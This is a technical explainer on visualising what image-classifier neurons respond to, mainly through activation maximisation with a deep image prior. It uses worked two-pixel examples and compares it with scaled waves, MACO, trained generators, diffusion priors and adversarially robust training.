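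Blurring the image would help detect this. If both pixels of (0.6, 0.4) take their average value of 0.5, the activation falls from 5 to 1. For the neuron with the weight of 5, blurring (0.525, 0.475) in the same way lowers the activation only from 1.25 to 1. With a real classifier, one could blur the finished image slightly and measure how far the logit drops. Blurring also removes legitimate detail such as fur, so this drop should be compared with the drop for photographs of the same class.

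Unlike in denoising, stopping early doesn't change the shares in this example. A linear neuron has the same gradient everywhere, so every step adds the same mixture. More steps only raise the activation (the generator takes about 21 steps to reach an activation of 26). In an actual search the shares would shift, because a real neuron's gradient changes with the image, the sigmoid limits the pixels, and Adam rescales the steps.

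### AlexNet and VGG-16

Ulyanov and colleagues tested the method on output neurons of AlexNet and VGG-16. They chose four classes (black swan, goose, frog and cheeseburger) and made one image for each combination of class, classifier and prior (deep image prior or TV). ImageNet has separate classes for bullfrogs, tree frogs and tailed frogs. The notebook takes the first label that contains the requested word, so "frog" selects the bullfrog.

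For AlexNet, *Deep Image Prior* describes the images from the deep image prior as more natural and easier to interpret than those from total variation. For VGG-16, it says that "the effect is not as clear". The caption to the same images is more positive and claims more interpretable results for both classifiers, particularly AlexNet. The more cautious wording is safer to rely on because the comparison has only four images per classifier and prior.

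They also show deep-image-prior images for 42 randomly selected AlexNet classes, including missile, pretzel, abacus, hyena and oscilloscope. The random selection prevents them from choosing only the classes that work well. Each class has only one image, so we can't tell how much the images vary between runs. There are no images of these classes made with the TV prior and none from VGG-16, so these images can't extend the comparison.

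Ulyanov and colleagues give no score for any of these images, and no viewers rated them. The labels above the images make them easier to recognise, because someone who reads "pretzel" will look for a pretzel. A better test would hide the labels and ask viewers to choose the class from a list. The 42 classes include five dog breeds, among them the Norwich terrier and the keeshond, so this test could also show whether the images depict specific breeds or only dogs in general.

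The logits are missing too, so it is impossible to tell how much the two sets of images differ in activation. In the two-pixel example, the generator's step raised the activation much less than the direct step did. A natural-looking image with a far lower logit than the TV image would still be informative, but it would represent a different compromise between activation and appearance.

The TV images may also come from a weak version of that method. The notebook contains an optional TV search over pixels, which uses the blurring β = 2 penalty and starts from an almost uniform grey. It lacks the random shifts and brightness limits that Mahendran and Vedaldi had added to their version. The released code can't run this search properly, because the optimiser holds one copy of the image while the classifier receives another that never changes. A different version must have produced the published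 TV images, and Ulyanov and colleagues don't describe its settings.

If that version also searched without limits on pixel values, part of the difference between the priors could come from the sigmoid, which only the generator has. A TV search with a sigmoid on its pixels would separate the effect of limiting pixel values from that of the untrained generator.

### Why VGG-16 might benefit less

The difference between the deep image prior and TV is less clear for VGG-16 than for AlexNet. This doesn't imply that the deep image prior produces worse images for VGG-16. Ulyanov and colleagues don't explain the result, but the simplest conjecture is that TV already works better on VGG-16 than on AlexNet.

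The search may also have been too short. Ulyanov and colleagues used about three times as many steps to invert VGG-19, which is similar to VGG-16, as to invert AlexNet, but they list no separate number of steps for activation maximisation on VGG-16. If a deeper classifier needs more steps here too, the VGG-16 images come from an unfinished search. Saving the image and the logit at regular intervals during a longer run would test this.

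VGG-16 might also respond more strongly than AlexNet to fine patterns. Its first filters are 3 pixels wide and move one pixel at a time, while AlexNet's are 11 pixels wide and move four at a time, so VGG-16's output neurons could give more weight to pixel-sized patterns. In the two-pixel example, increasing that weight from 5 to 20 was enough to overcome the generator's bias towards smooth images. If this is the reason, a slight blur should lower the logits of the VGG-16 images by a larger fraction than those of the AlexNet images.

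The generator's settings may suit AlexNet better than VGG-16. The paper gives one set for both classifiers, and AlexNet is the notebook's default. Results in restoration varied greatly with the generator's architecture, so VGG-16 might need a generator with a different depth or different filter widths. Tuning the generator separately for each classifier would show whether AlexNet keeps its advantage.

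## How the optimisation and its images go wrong

Ulyanov and colleagues set the number of steps for the VGG-16 search in advance, so nothing in their published procedure would show if the search had stopped too early. A search can also become unstable, or run normally and still produce a misleading image.

### When to stop

In denoising, the loss gives no sign of when to stop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, measure how much the image is still changing. At every step, they take the last W images and compute their running variance:

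$$\mathrm{VAR} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} \| x_w - \bar{x} \|^2$$

Here x̄ is the average of the W images, and W is 100 by default. The variance starts high because the main structures of the picture form quickly. It drops when the images cluster around the clean picture, and rises again when noise starts to move them away from it. The search ends once 1,000 steps have passed without a new minimum, and it returns the image from the step with the lowest variance.

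On 1,024 photographs with real camera noise, the rule's choice was on average 0.92 dB worse than the best image of the same run, and over 95% of its choices were within 2 dB of the best. Scores that rate the quality of a single image did much worse as stopping rules, sometimes missing the best image by more than 10 dB. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the capped network of Shi and colleagues, it stopped after 3,962 steps on average for weak noise, with a standard deviation of 2,506, so no fixed number of steps would have suited most images.

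The theory supports the rule less strongly than these results do. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a generator with a constant Jacobian, the variance always falls if the step size is small enough. In the two-pixel denoising example, for instance, the pixels move by about 2.5 in the first step, 0.01 in the eleventh and 0.006 in the 101st, and nothing in these movements shows when the image passes close to (5, 5). The rise seen with real generators must come from something this calculation leaves out, such as the changing Jacobian or the Adam optimiser.

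The rule doesn't work well for every kind of restoration either. In *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) report that it often works well for denoising but can be far from optimal for medical imaging. On X-ray measurements of a walnut, the rule gave a better image than running the search to the end, but a worse one than the best image produced along the way.

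Inverting the representation of a clean photograph doesn't require early stopping. For activation maximisation, a program could compute the running variance, since this needs only the images. But Wang and colleagues tested the method only on restoration, and it depends on the search passing near a clean image. With the linear neuron from the previous section, every step moves the image by the same amount, so the variance never changes. The rule would wait 1,000 steps and then return the image from step 100, only because the first window ends there. With a real neuron the variance may well have a minimum, for instance when many pixels are close to black or white and the sigmoid slows their change, but the image at that minimum wouldn't necessarily be the most natural one.

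In practice, as Nguyen and colleagues note, people stop at a chosen activation or after a set number of steps. A chosen activation is more meaningful if it is based on the activations that photographs produce. For example, if photographs of black swans typically gave a logit of 25, an image with a logit of 300 would be far outside the range the classifier produces for real swans. Repeating the blur test from the previous section every 100 steps can also help. If the sharp image's activation keeps rising after the blurred copy's has levelled off, the extra steps are adding only fine detail.

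Adding a TV penalty to the generator's loss would make the stopping point less important, because the search could settle where a higher activation no longer outweighs the penalty. The notebook has a setting for this, zero by default. A user who turns it on has to choose the penalty's weight instead of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues warn that, in denoising, a badly chosen penalty still allows noise into the image, and a well-chosen one can take more than ten times as many steps to reach its best image.

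### Sudden jumps in the loss

A search can also fail abruptly. Ulyanov and colleagues found that when the loss gets close to a certain value, it tends to jump and the image becomes blurred, after which the loss falls again until the next jump. To fix this, they compare the loss at consecutive steps and, if it has risen by more than a threshold, return to the previous step's weights. They don't give the threshold or explain the jumps.

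Adam could be causing the jumps. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, averaged over roughly the last 1,000 steps with the usual settings. After a long run of small gradients, this average is small. If the gradient then becomes 100 times larger, the next step is more than three times the learning rate, and this can happen to many weights at once. If so, lowering the learning rate during the search should make the jumps smaller.

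In activation maximisation, a jump would appear as a sudden drop in the activation and a blurred image. The notebook never returns to earlier weights and keeps the last image instead of the best one, so a jump shortly before step 3,100 would ruin the result. Saving the weights whenever the activation reaches a new high would prevent this. Any threshold for returning to earlier weights has to allow for the fresh noise in z, which makes the activation fluctuate at every step.

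A plot of the activation shows whether a jump or something else caused the blur. If the activation rises steadily and the picture is still blurred, the search is probably too short or the prior too strong. A collapse to a single colour, as in the CLIP inversions, is a different failure. Returning to the previous step wouldn't help if the search had been moving towards that colour throughout.

In the notes with their code, Ulyanov and colleagues also warn that the search may not converge on some graphics cards. They had problems with the Tesla V100 and P40. They advise users to reproduce a published result first, preferably removing text from a photograph. If that fails, they suggest computing in double precision or switching off cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast neural-network routines, which the activation-maximisation notebook switches on. The code dates from 2018 and requires an equally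 old version of PyTorch, so current software may not have the problem, but reproducing the result takes only a few minutes.

### Dependence on settings and seeds

Ulyanov and colleagues say that a wide range of settings gives acceptable results, but the best results require tuning for the task and possibly for each image. They used learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, depending on the task. When they filled a large hole in a photograph, lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 visibly changed the result.

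Kattamis, Adel and Weller (2019), in *Exploring Properties of the Deep Image Prior*, also found that most changes to the generator made little or no difference, but the method failed when they removed the skip connections or made the generator very shallow. Hole-filling, however, works better without skip connections, so whether to use them depends on the task.

The microscope study by Meyer and colleagues shows how much tuning can gain. They tried 70 generators on each image and recorded the result every 100 steps up to step 3,000. On 55 images that they had not used to choose the settings, the averages were:

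| Settings | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Original settings of Ulyanov and colleagues | 31.90 |
| One setting for all images, the best on average | 33.72 |
| Best setting for the same microscope type and specimen | 34.99 |
| Best setting for each image, found with the clean image | 35.56 |

About half of the possible gain came from choosing one setting suited to microscope images in general, and most of the rest from adapting it to the type of image. The best number of steps was often 300 to 500 for widefield microscopes and up to 2,900 for other types. Even patches of the same image could need different generators.

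The result also depends on how one measures success. When Meyer and colleagues chose settings by mean absolute error, the images were very smooth and had lost almost all the structure inside the cells. Choosing by LPIPS, a measure based on the activations of a trained network, kept more detail but also more noise. In the end they combined LPIPS with PSNR.

Activation maximisation has no reference image to compare the result with. Someone who tunes the generator until the "goose" image looks like a goose puts some of their own expectations into it. Tuning for the highest activation would favour the generator with the weakest prior. It would be safer to tune on photographs, for example by inverting their representations, and then use the same settings for every neuron. However, settings that work for inversion may not work as well for activation maximisation.

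The random seed determines both the code tensor z and the starting weights. The choice of z alone can matter a lot. Arridge and colleagues computed the patterns with the highest gain for an untrained generator, once with random noise as z and once with a rough reconstruction of the walnut. The patterns looked more like the walnut with the rough reconstruction. That helps when reconstructing the walnut, but in activation maximisation an informative z would add shapes that come from z rather than from what activates the neuron. Random noise is therefore the better choice, and comparing images from several seeds shows which details depend on the seed.

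### Several parts and no whole

Images from activation maximisation often contain several pieces of an object instead of one complete object. Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images, made with various handcrafted priors, that show pieces of pepper scattered across the frame.

Suppose each patch of shiny green skin adds 4 to the "bell pepper" logit, and arranging three patches into a complete pepper adds another 2. One complete pepper then scores 14, while six scattered patches score 24. The search would therefore produce the scattered patches, even though the classifier does respond to the arrangement.

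Nguyen and colleagues suspect that searching over pixels makes this worse, because changes to individual pixels rarely add up to a coherent object. A deep generator should help, since its coarse levels can change large areas together. But it favours repetition and has no information about how many stems a pepper has. Ulyanov and colleagues don't discuss whether their class images contain repeated parts.

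One could test whether the classifier relies on the whole object by cutting photographs of peppers into tiles, shuffling them and comparing the logits before and after. If the logit hardly changes, the classifier depends little on the arrangement, and the scattered image represents it fairly. If the logit falls sharply, the search has probably found an easier way to reach a high activation, although the new edges between tiles could also lower the logit.

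Earlier methods tried to produce a single object by concentrating changes near the centre of the image, starting from an average of training photographs, or generating the image at gradually increasing sizes. Nguyen and colleagues judge that these methods help somewhat but need extra settings and still leave the images far from realistic.

The notebook has an option of the first kind, currently switched off, that penalises brightness more than 100 pixels from the centre, leaving less room for copies. Starting from an average photograph is harder with a deep image prior because the first image comes from random weights. One would have to fit the generator to the average photograph first, and the result would no longer be independent of training images.

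### Neurons that respond to several kinds of image

Some neurons respond strongly to quite different images. Nguyen and colleagues call these neurons *multifaceted* and give the example of one in a variant of AlexNet that responds to both human and lion faces. A single image can easily give the impression that the neuron detects only one of the two.

Suppose the neuron's activation is the larger of two scores, one for human faces and one for lion faces. The starting image scores 1.0 for human and 0.9 for lion. A small change to the lion score doesn't affect the activation, so the gradient only improves the human face. As the human score grows, a lion face becomes less likely to appear. If the neuron adds the two scores instead, the search may produce a mixture of both faces, which is no easier to interpret.

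Running the search again with new seeds can miss a facet, because searches from different random images often end in similar places, as Nguyen and colleagues report. In the example, the search could produce a human face every time because one is slightly easier to produce. Photographs are a better check, but only if there are enough of them, since even the nine that excite a neuron most may all show the same facet.

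In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues proposed a remedy called multifaceted feature visualisation. They sort training photographs into groups, average each group and start a separate search from each average. To use this with a deep image prior, one would fit the generator to each average before maximising the activation. The averages influence the result, so a lion in the final image, for example, is informative only if the search has made it clearer or raised the activation well above what the average itself produces.

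Nguyen and colleagues also describe methods that don't need photographs. One rewards the new image for differing from an earlier one. This would work with an untrained generator too, but the user has to decide what counts as different. If the measure is pixel distance, a new background colour may be enough. Another activates two neurons together. Pairing "bird" with "apron" and then with "candles" gives two different birds. The second neuron also adds its own content, so only what belongs to the bird is evidence about the "bird" neuron.

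### Patterns that a viewer can't interpret

A picture can also excite a neuron through detail that means nothing to a person. Kattamis and colleagues studied this with adversarial examples, which are photographs with small changes calculated to make a classifier mislabel them. They used an altered photograph as the target for an untrained generator, as in denoising, and classified the generator's output every 100 steps with the network ResNet18.

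For 20 photographs and three ways of calculating the changes that misled the classifier, its confidence in the correct class rose early and then fell as the output approached the altered photograph. For a picture of a knife, the confidence passed 50% after 200 steps, though the output was still very blurred at 300 to 400 steps. The generator therefore reproduced the shape of the object before it reproduced the misleading changes.

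They then used the generator as a defence on 500 photographs that ResNet18 classified correctly when unaltered. FGSM changes every pixel once by the same amount, up or down, whichever is worse for the classifier. The basic iterative method does this in several smaller steps, and the least-likely method steers towards the class that the classifier considers least probable. The figures are the percentage of photographs classified correctly:

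| Photographs | Without generator | After 500 steps | After 750 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 | 67.5 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| FGSM, strength 2 | 21.7 | 66.2 | 73.1 | 75.1 |
| FGSM, strength 5 | 3.5 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| FGSM, strength 10 | 2.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Basic iterative, strength 10 | 0.2 | 61.8 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| Least-likely, strength 10 | 1.1 | 64.2 | 73.5 | 78.5 |

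After 500 steps, accuracy was 66.2% under the weakest attack and 67.5% on unaltered photographs, so the attack lowered accuracy only slightly more than the generator's blur alone. Between 750 and 1,000 steps, accuracy fell under the strongest FGSM attack while it was still rising on unaltered photographs, so the attack's harmful changes were returning to the images.

This is less reassuring for activation maximisation, where the gradient passes through the generator, so the search can find whichever misleading patterns the generator produces easily. The attacks in this experiment were calculated without taking the generator into account, and the generator happened to be slow to reproduce them. Stopping activation maximisation early doesn't necessarily keep misleading patterns out, because they can build up from the first step. Some may not be fine detail, as the clean "baseball" fooling image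 showed.

The procedure of Kattamis and colleagues could serve as a test, however. One would fit a new generator to a finished class image, without involving the classifier in the fitting, and record the logit every 100 steps. If the logit recovers as soon as the main shapes are visible, those shapes probably cause most of the response, whereas if it recovers only near the end, fine detail does. The new generator should have a different architecture, because the original one may be able to reproduce its own fine patterns quickly.

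Kattamis and colleagues also compared two sets of small images from earlier research, one with features that classifiers use reliably and one with features that predict the class but mean nothing to people. Confidence in the correct class had an early peak for the first set and an early dip for the second. This suggests that the generator picks up meaningful features first, though the researchers describe the effect as very subtle.

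### Running time

Most of these tests require running the search again, which is slow. Ulyanov and colleagues report that each image takes several minutes, and they consider the method probably too slow for most practical uses. At five minutes per image, their 42 AlexNet class images would take three and a half hours, and five seeds for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 17 days on one graphics card.

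Other measurements are of the same order. The microscope study's full search took 33 days, or about four minutes per run if each of the 70 generators ran once on each of 165 images. On an older Tesla K40 card, Wang and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per denoising step, or 23 minutes for 3,100 steps. Their stopping rule added 0.30 seconds per step, but a variant that doesn't store the last 100 images added only 0.003. The generator for activation maximisation is smaller than the usual one for denoising, but each step also runs the classifier.

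Researchers have worked less on speed than on overfitting. Alkhouri and colleagues knew of only one method that directly addresses the slow search. Arridge and colleagues describe another way to save time, which is to train the generator on artificial images first and start each search from the resulting weights. This is a reasonable trade for medical scans, but when studying a classifier it gives up the main advantage of an untrained generator. Reusing the weights from one class image to start the next has a similar drawback, because parts of a frog, for example, could remain in the image of a goose.

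## How other priors compare

The deep image prior needs no training images, but it takes several minutes per picture and discourages misleading detail without preventing it. Some methods replace the untrained generator with simpler constraints and run faster. Others use a trained generator, which makes the pictures more realistic but may add content from its training photographs. Another approach uses no image prior and instead trains the classifier differently.

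### Random shifts and scaled waves

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspect that part of the noise in searches without a prior comes from the classifier's layers. Pooling and strided convolutions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the search adds them to the image.

Their first remedy is to transform the image at random before every step, so that the search maximises an average:

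$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\,\Phi(\tau(x))_m\,\big]$$

Here τ is a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change in size of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and another shift of up to 8 pixels. Patterns that excite the neuron only in one exact position no longer help much.

For the two-pixel neuron Φ(x) = 6x₁ − 4x₂, a shift swaps the pixels. If this happens half the time, the average activation is x₁ + x₂, so the alternating pattern contributes nothing. The two-pixel generator only reduced that pattern's share to 20%. But a neuron that computes |x₁ − x₂| responds equally before and after the swap, so random shifts don't remove fine textures that excite a neuron wherever they appear.

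The second remedy uses the Fourier transform, written 𝓕, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Instead of the pixels, the search adjusts a number v for each wave:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(b \odot v)$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each wave by its own scale factor b. The factors are large for slow waves and small for fast ones, matching the waves' usual strength in photographs. A gradient step on v changes each wave b² times as much as a direct step on the pixels would, so b² is the wave's gain.

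In a two-pixel image, the only waves are the sum and the difference of the pixels. With b = 1 for the sum and 0.1 for the difference, the gains are 1 and 0.01, exactly as for the two-pixel generator, and plain gradient steps would give the same images with either method. In practice, the methods differ because a real generator's gains depend on its architecture and change during the search, whereas b is a fixed list that anyone can inspect. (Olah and colleagues also use Adam, which alters the proportions.)

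The method needs a few statistics from photographs, including how strongly red, green and blue values correlate, but no trained generator. The search takes 2,560 steps, and each step runs only the classifier.

Like an untrained generator, this parametrisation can represent any image, so it isn't obvious that it acts as a prior. Olah and colleagues are unsure whether it only speeds up the search or also changes where the search ends. It did seem to reduce fine patterns when they switched off their other regularisers.

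### A network that turns coordinates into colours

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev et al., 2018) uses a network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. As with the deep image prior, the search adjusts the network's weights. The network has no code tensor and no convolutions, so neighbouring pixels look alike only because similar coordinates tend to give similar colours. During the search, large shapes appear before fine details.

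Mordvintsev and colleagues compare the images' distinctive style to paintings made with beams of light. The style depends heavily on the number of layers and the type of non-linearity. In *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis*, Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez (2019) write that these networks make images too smooth, and extend the design to recover fine detail.

In Chakrabarty and Maji's experiment, a coordinate-based network removed noise as well as a convolutional generator did. The networks weren't the same, but the contrast suggests that success at denoising doesn't reliably predict how class images will look. If sweeping curves appear for every neuron, they aren't evidence that any particular neuron responds to curves.

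A coordinate network can also render its image at any resolution. The classifier processes the image only at its own input resolution, so any finer detail comes from the coordinate network alone.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that the scaled-wave method fails on modern classifiers, however many random transformations they add. They used it to make ten images for each ImageNet class with a vision transformer (ViT). On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, a problem the researchers hadn't observed with older classifiers such as VGG. Small scale factors only slow the growth of high-frequency waves, so a strong enough gradient can still build them up.

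Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over a set of photographs 𝒟, such as ImageNet, and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Phi\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)_m\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

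The finished image is 𝓕⁻¹(r e^{iφ*}). Fel and colleagues chose this constraint because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The random transformations crop the image, keeping about a quarter of it on average, and add noise. The search takes 256 steps.

The deep image prior's preference for low frequencies is implicit and has no fixed limit, so fine patterns can keep growing as the search continues. MACO limits them explicitly. For a linear neuron that gives wave i a weight of wᵢ, the best phases make every wave contribute rᵢ|wᵢ|, so the wave's share of the activation is

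$$\frac{r_i |w_i|}{\sum_j r_j |w_j|}$$

With the generator, the share was proportional to λᵢwᵢ², where λᵢ is the gain. The table compares the two for a two-pixel neuron with a weight of 1 on the sum. The generator has gains of 1 and 0.01, and the fixed magnitudes are 10 for the sum and 1 for the difference. (With only two pixels, choosing the phase means choosing the sign.)

| Weight on the difference | Its share, pixel search | Its share, generator | Its share, fixed magnitudes |
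|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 20% | 33% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 80% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

Fixing the magnitudes helps more when the neuron is more sensitive to the fine pattern, but the pattern can still cause most of the activation.

The drawback is that every neuron gets the same magnitudes. The search can't strengthen the stripes for a neuron that detects fine stripes, and an image for a neuron that prefers clear sky must still contain an average amount of detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs, for instance to reveal that a classifier relies on something irrelevant.

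One method shows which parts of an image matter by averaging the pixel gradients over the whole search and making areas with small gradients transparent. This adds almost no computation, because backpropagation already produces these gradients. It would also work with a deep image prior, whose generator fills in the whole picture even when the neuron depends on one small patch.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the scaled-wave method and with a pixel search that used the same ten transformations as the scaled waves. They made 500 class images per method for each of three classifiers. FlexiViT is another vision transformer, and ResNetV2 is a deep convolutional network. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, so lower is better. They also had six other classifiers label the images, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy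 among the six:

| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| FID, scaled waves | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID, pixels | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Accuracy of other classifiers, MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| Accuracy of other classifiers, scaled waves | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

The differences in FID are modest, and FID may favour MACO because MACO builds the frequency content of photographs into its images. The other classifiers' accuracy is stronger evidence, since a meaningless pattern that strongly activates one classifier is less likely to get the same label from six others. However, an image that correctly shows a quirk of one classifier also scores poorly on this measure.

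On FlexiViT, MACO reached a higher average logit than the scaled waves (5.1 against 3.2) and a better FID. Removing the transparency, the crops and the noise raised the logit to 11.7 but worsened the FID from 211 to 325. Like the penalties in earlier methods, these techniques made the images more natural but lowered the activation.

MACO's magnitudes come from everyday photographs, so they may not suit other kinds of image. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that simple activation maximisation gave too little insight into classifiers of medical images, and tried adding constraints based on regularities in those images. MACO could take its magnitudes from X-rays instead of photographs, while the deep image prior needs no such statistics.

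### Searching the input of a trained generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, reverse the roles of weights and input in the deep image prior. Their generator G is already trained, its weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts its input y:

$$\max_y \; \Phi(G(y))_m - \lambda\|y\|$$

G is one of the stronger inverting networks that Ulyanov and colleagues left out of their comparison. It was trained on ImageNet photographs to turn the 4,096 activations at fc6 of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, back into an image. The search keeps each number in y within a range based on the activations that photographs produce.

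The results look much more like photographs than earlier class images do, and they often show one complete object. This depends on which layer the generator inverts. Generators for convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those for fully connected layers produced coherent scenes. The suggested reason is that each number in a convolutional code describes a small region, so the number of objects in the picture has to be settled region by region during the search, whereas a code from fc6, a fully connected layer, describes the whole image.

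A generator this good could be supplying the realism by itself. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered copies. For one classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. Using the same generator for all three, they got mostly normal images for the ordinary classes, and images with cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail for the altered ones.

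The generator can therefore draw unnatural pictures, and their layout, colour and sharpness depend on the neuron. But the alterations affected every photograph in a class, so the test can't show whether the generator adds a likely background or completes an animal whose legs make no difference to the neuron.

Nguyen and colleagues also investigated why some images show incomplete objects. The images for "school bus" didn't show a whole bus in a typical view, and only 2% of the training photographs in that class did, compared with 31% for "table lamp". They moved the typical views of school buses and four other kinds of object into new classes and trained another classifier. Maximising the activation of the neuron for the new school-bus class then produced whole buses with wheels and windows. An incomplete object can therefore result from the training photographs rather than a weakness in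 the search.

The generator can reveal a mistake in the network under study. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images contained branches but no birds. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. A generator that only filled in likely content might well have drawn a bird.

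But the generator works better for some classifiers than for others. It worked well on an AlexNet trained to recognise places, but gave less sharp images for a heavily modified network that recognises actions in video. On ImageNet classifiers, image quality fell from CaffeNet to GoogLeNet and again to ResNet-50, whose architecture is the least similar to CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues point out that greater depth might also make the search harder. In either case, clearer images from CaffeNet don't show that it has learned clearer features. The generator also draws faces badly, so a distorted face is weak evidence about what the neuron detects.

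The untrained generator has no built-in link to one classifier, although tuning its settings on AlexNet could create a similar bias.

### Diffusion models as priors

The 2019 survey also describes activation maximisation as a walk through the space of images, with the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(\text{class} \mid x)}{\partial x} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \text{noise}$$

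The ε₁ term moves towards the class. The ε₂ term is the image prior, and TV is a rough version of it.

A network trained to remove noise can supply a better one. If D(x) is its best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image x, and the noise has strength σ, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{D(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

where p_σ is the distribution of noisy images. Suppose both pixels are equal in every training image. For (7, 3), D returns (5, 5), so with σ = 1 the gradient is (−2, 2), which points to the nearest image with equal pixels.

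A *diffusion model* is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. Tekalp (2026) explains in *Image Modeling* how the same gradient can be used to restore damaged images and to generate new ones. In principle, one could study a neuron by adding the classifier's gradient at each denoising step.

Guidance is difficult because the early images are mostly noise. Tekalp calls guidance by a separate classifier "notoriously unstable and prone to adversarial artifacts", even if the classifier can handle noisy inputs. Text-to-image systems usually avoid the problem with *classifier-free guidance*, in which one network predicts the image with and without the caption, and the system amplifies the difference. That doesn't help here, because it doesn't use the classifier under study.

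A technique from image restoration seems more suitable. Diffusion posterior sampling estimates the clean image at each step, compares it with the measurements and backpropagates the mismatch through the estimate. For inversion, the mismatch would be

$$\|\Phi(D(x_t)) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2$$

where x_t is the current noisy image and x₀ is the original photograph. The classifier would then receive a denoised image at every step. This is an extrapolation, since Tekalp writes about restoring and generating images, not about neurons.

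A diffusion model trained on a huge photograph collection could fill in almost anything the classifier does not determine. For example, Shirakawa and colleagues got convincing pictures from shuffled brain data with a text-to-image model. A prompt that names the class would make this worse, because the prompt alone could produce the object. Nguyen and colleagues' test with altered classes would be a sensible check on any such method.

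### Training the classifier differently

All the methods so far change the search and leave the classifier alone. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, instead train the classifier to withstand small changes to its input:

$$\min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\omega(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

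Here ω stands for the classifier's weights, y is the correct label and L is the classification error. For every training photograph, an inner search finds the change δ that makes the error as large as possible, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The limit ε on the size of δ is 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, shifts each value by about 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

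The two-pixel neuron shows why this helps. Changing the image by a distance of 0.1 can move the activation by 2.8 when the weight on the difference is 20, but by only 0.16 when the weight is 0.5. Robust training therefore favours small weights on fine patterns unless those patterns are very useful for classification. With the weight at 0.5, a pixel search gives the alternating pattern a 20% share. The generator achieved the same share for a weight of 5 by lowering the gain on fine patterns rather than the neuron's own weight on them.

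Engstrom and colleagues inverted the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 by searching over pixels without any image prior, starting from an unrelated photograph. With ordinary training, the search matched the target representation, but the image often still looked like the starting photograph. With robust training, the image came to resemble the target, whichever photograph they started from. This held even for objects from classes absent from the training data. Activation maximisation also gave recognisable features, and the same neuron gave the same kind of feature from different starting images.

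Engstrom and colleagues argue that methods with an added prior, including the deep image prior, are not fully faithful to the classifier. Their own method avoids that problem, but its images show what the robust classifier responds to, which may differ from what the ordinary one responds to. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. Robust training also needs about eight times as many gradient computations, because the inner search takes seven steps. Retraining isn't an option for someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

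### The methods side by side

The entries on appearance come from separate experiments on different classifiers, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Image data needed | Appearance | Likely source of misleading content | Cost | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | None | Smooth, with repeated texture | Shading and texture from the generator | Several minutes per image | Inversion worked on DINOv2 but often failed on CLIP |
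| Scaled waves with random transformations | Colour and frequency statistics | Clear on GoogLeNet, noisy on ViT | Fine patterns that survive the transformations | 2,560 steps without a generator | Poor on ViT |
| Coordinate network | None | Smooth, in a distinctive style | The network's own style | A new weight search per image | No results in the 2018 article |
| MACO | Average magnitudes of photographs | More natural than scaled waves | Detail that the fixed magnitudes force into every image | 256 steps without a generator | Worked on ViT and FlexiViT |
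| Trained generator | ImageNet photographs | Close to photographs on CaffeNet | Objects and backgrounds from the training photographs | One long training run, then a search per image | No results in the 2016 paper |
| Diffusion model | A large photograph collection | Potentially photographic | Almost any plausible content | Very costly training, then many steps per image | Possible in principle |
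| Robust classifier | Only the classifier's own training set | Recognisable | Features that the ordinary classifier may lack | Retraining the classifier | Engstrom and colleagues used only convolutional networks |

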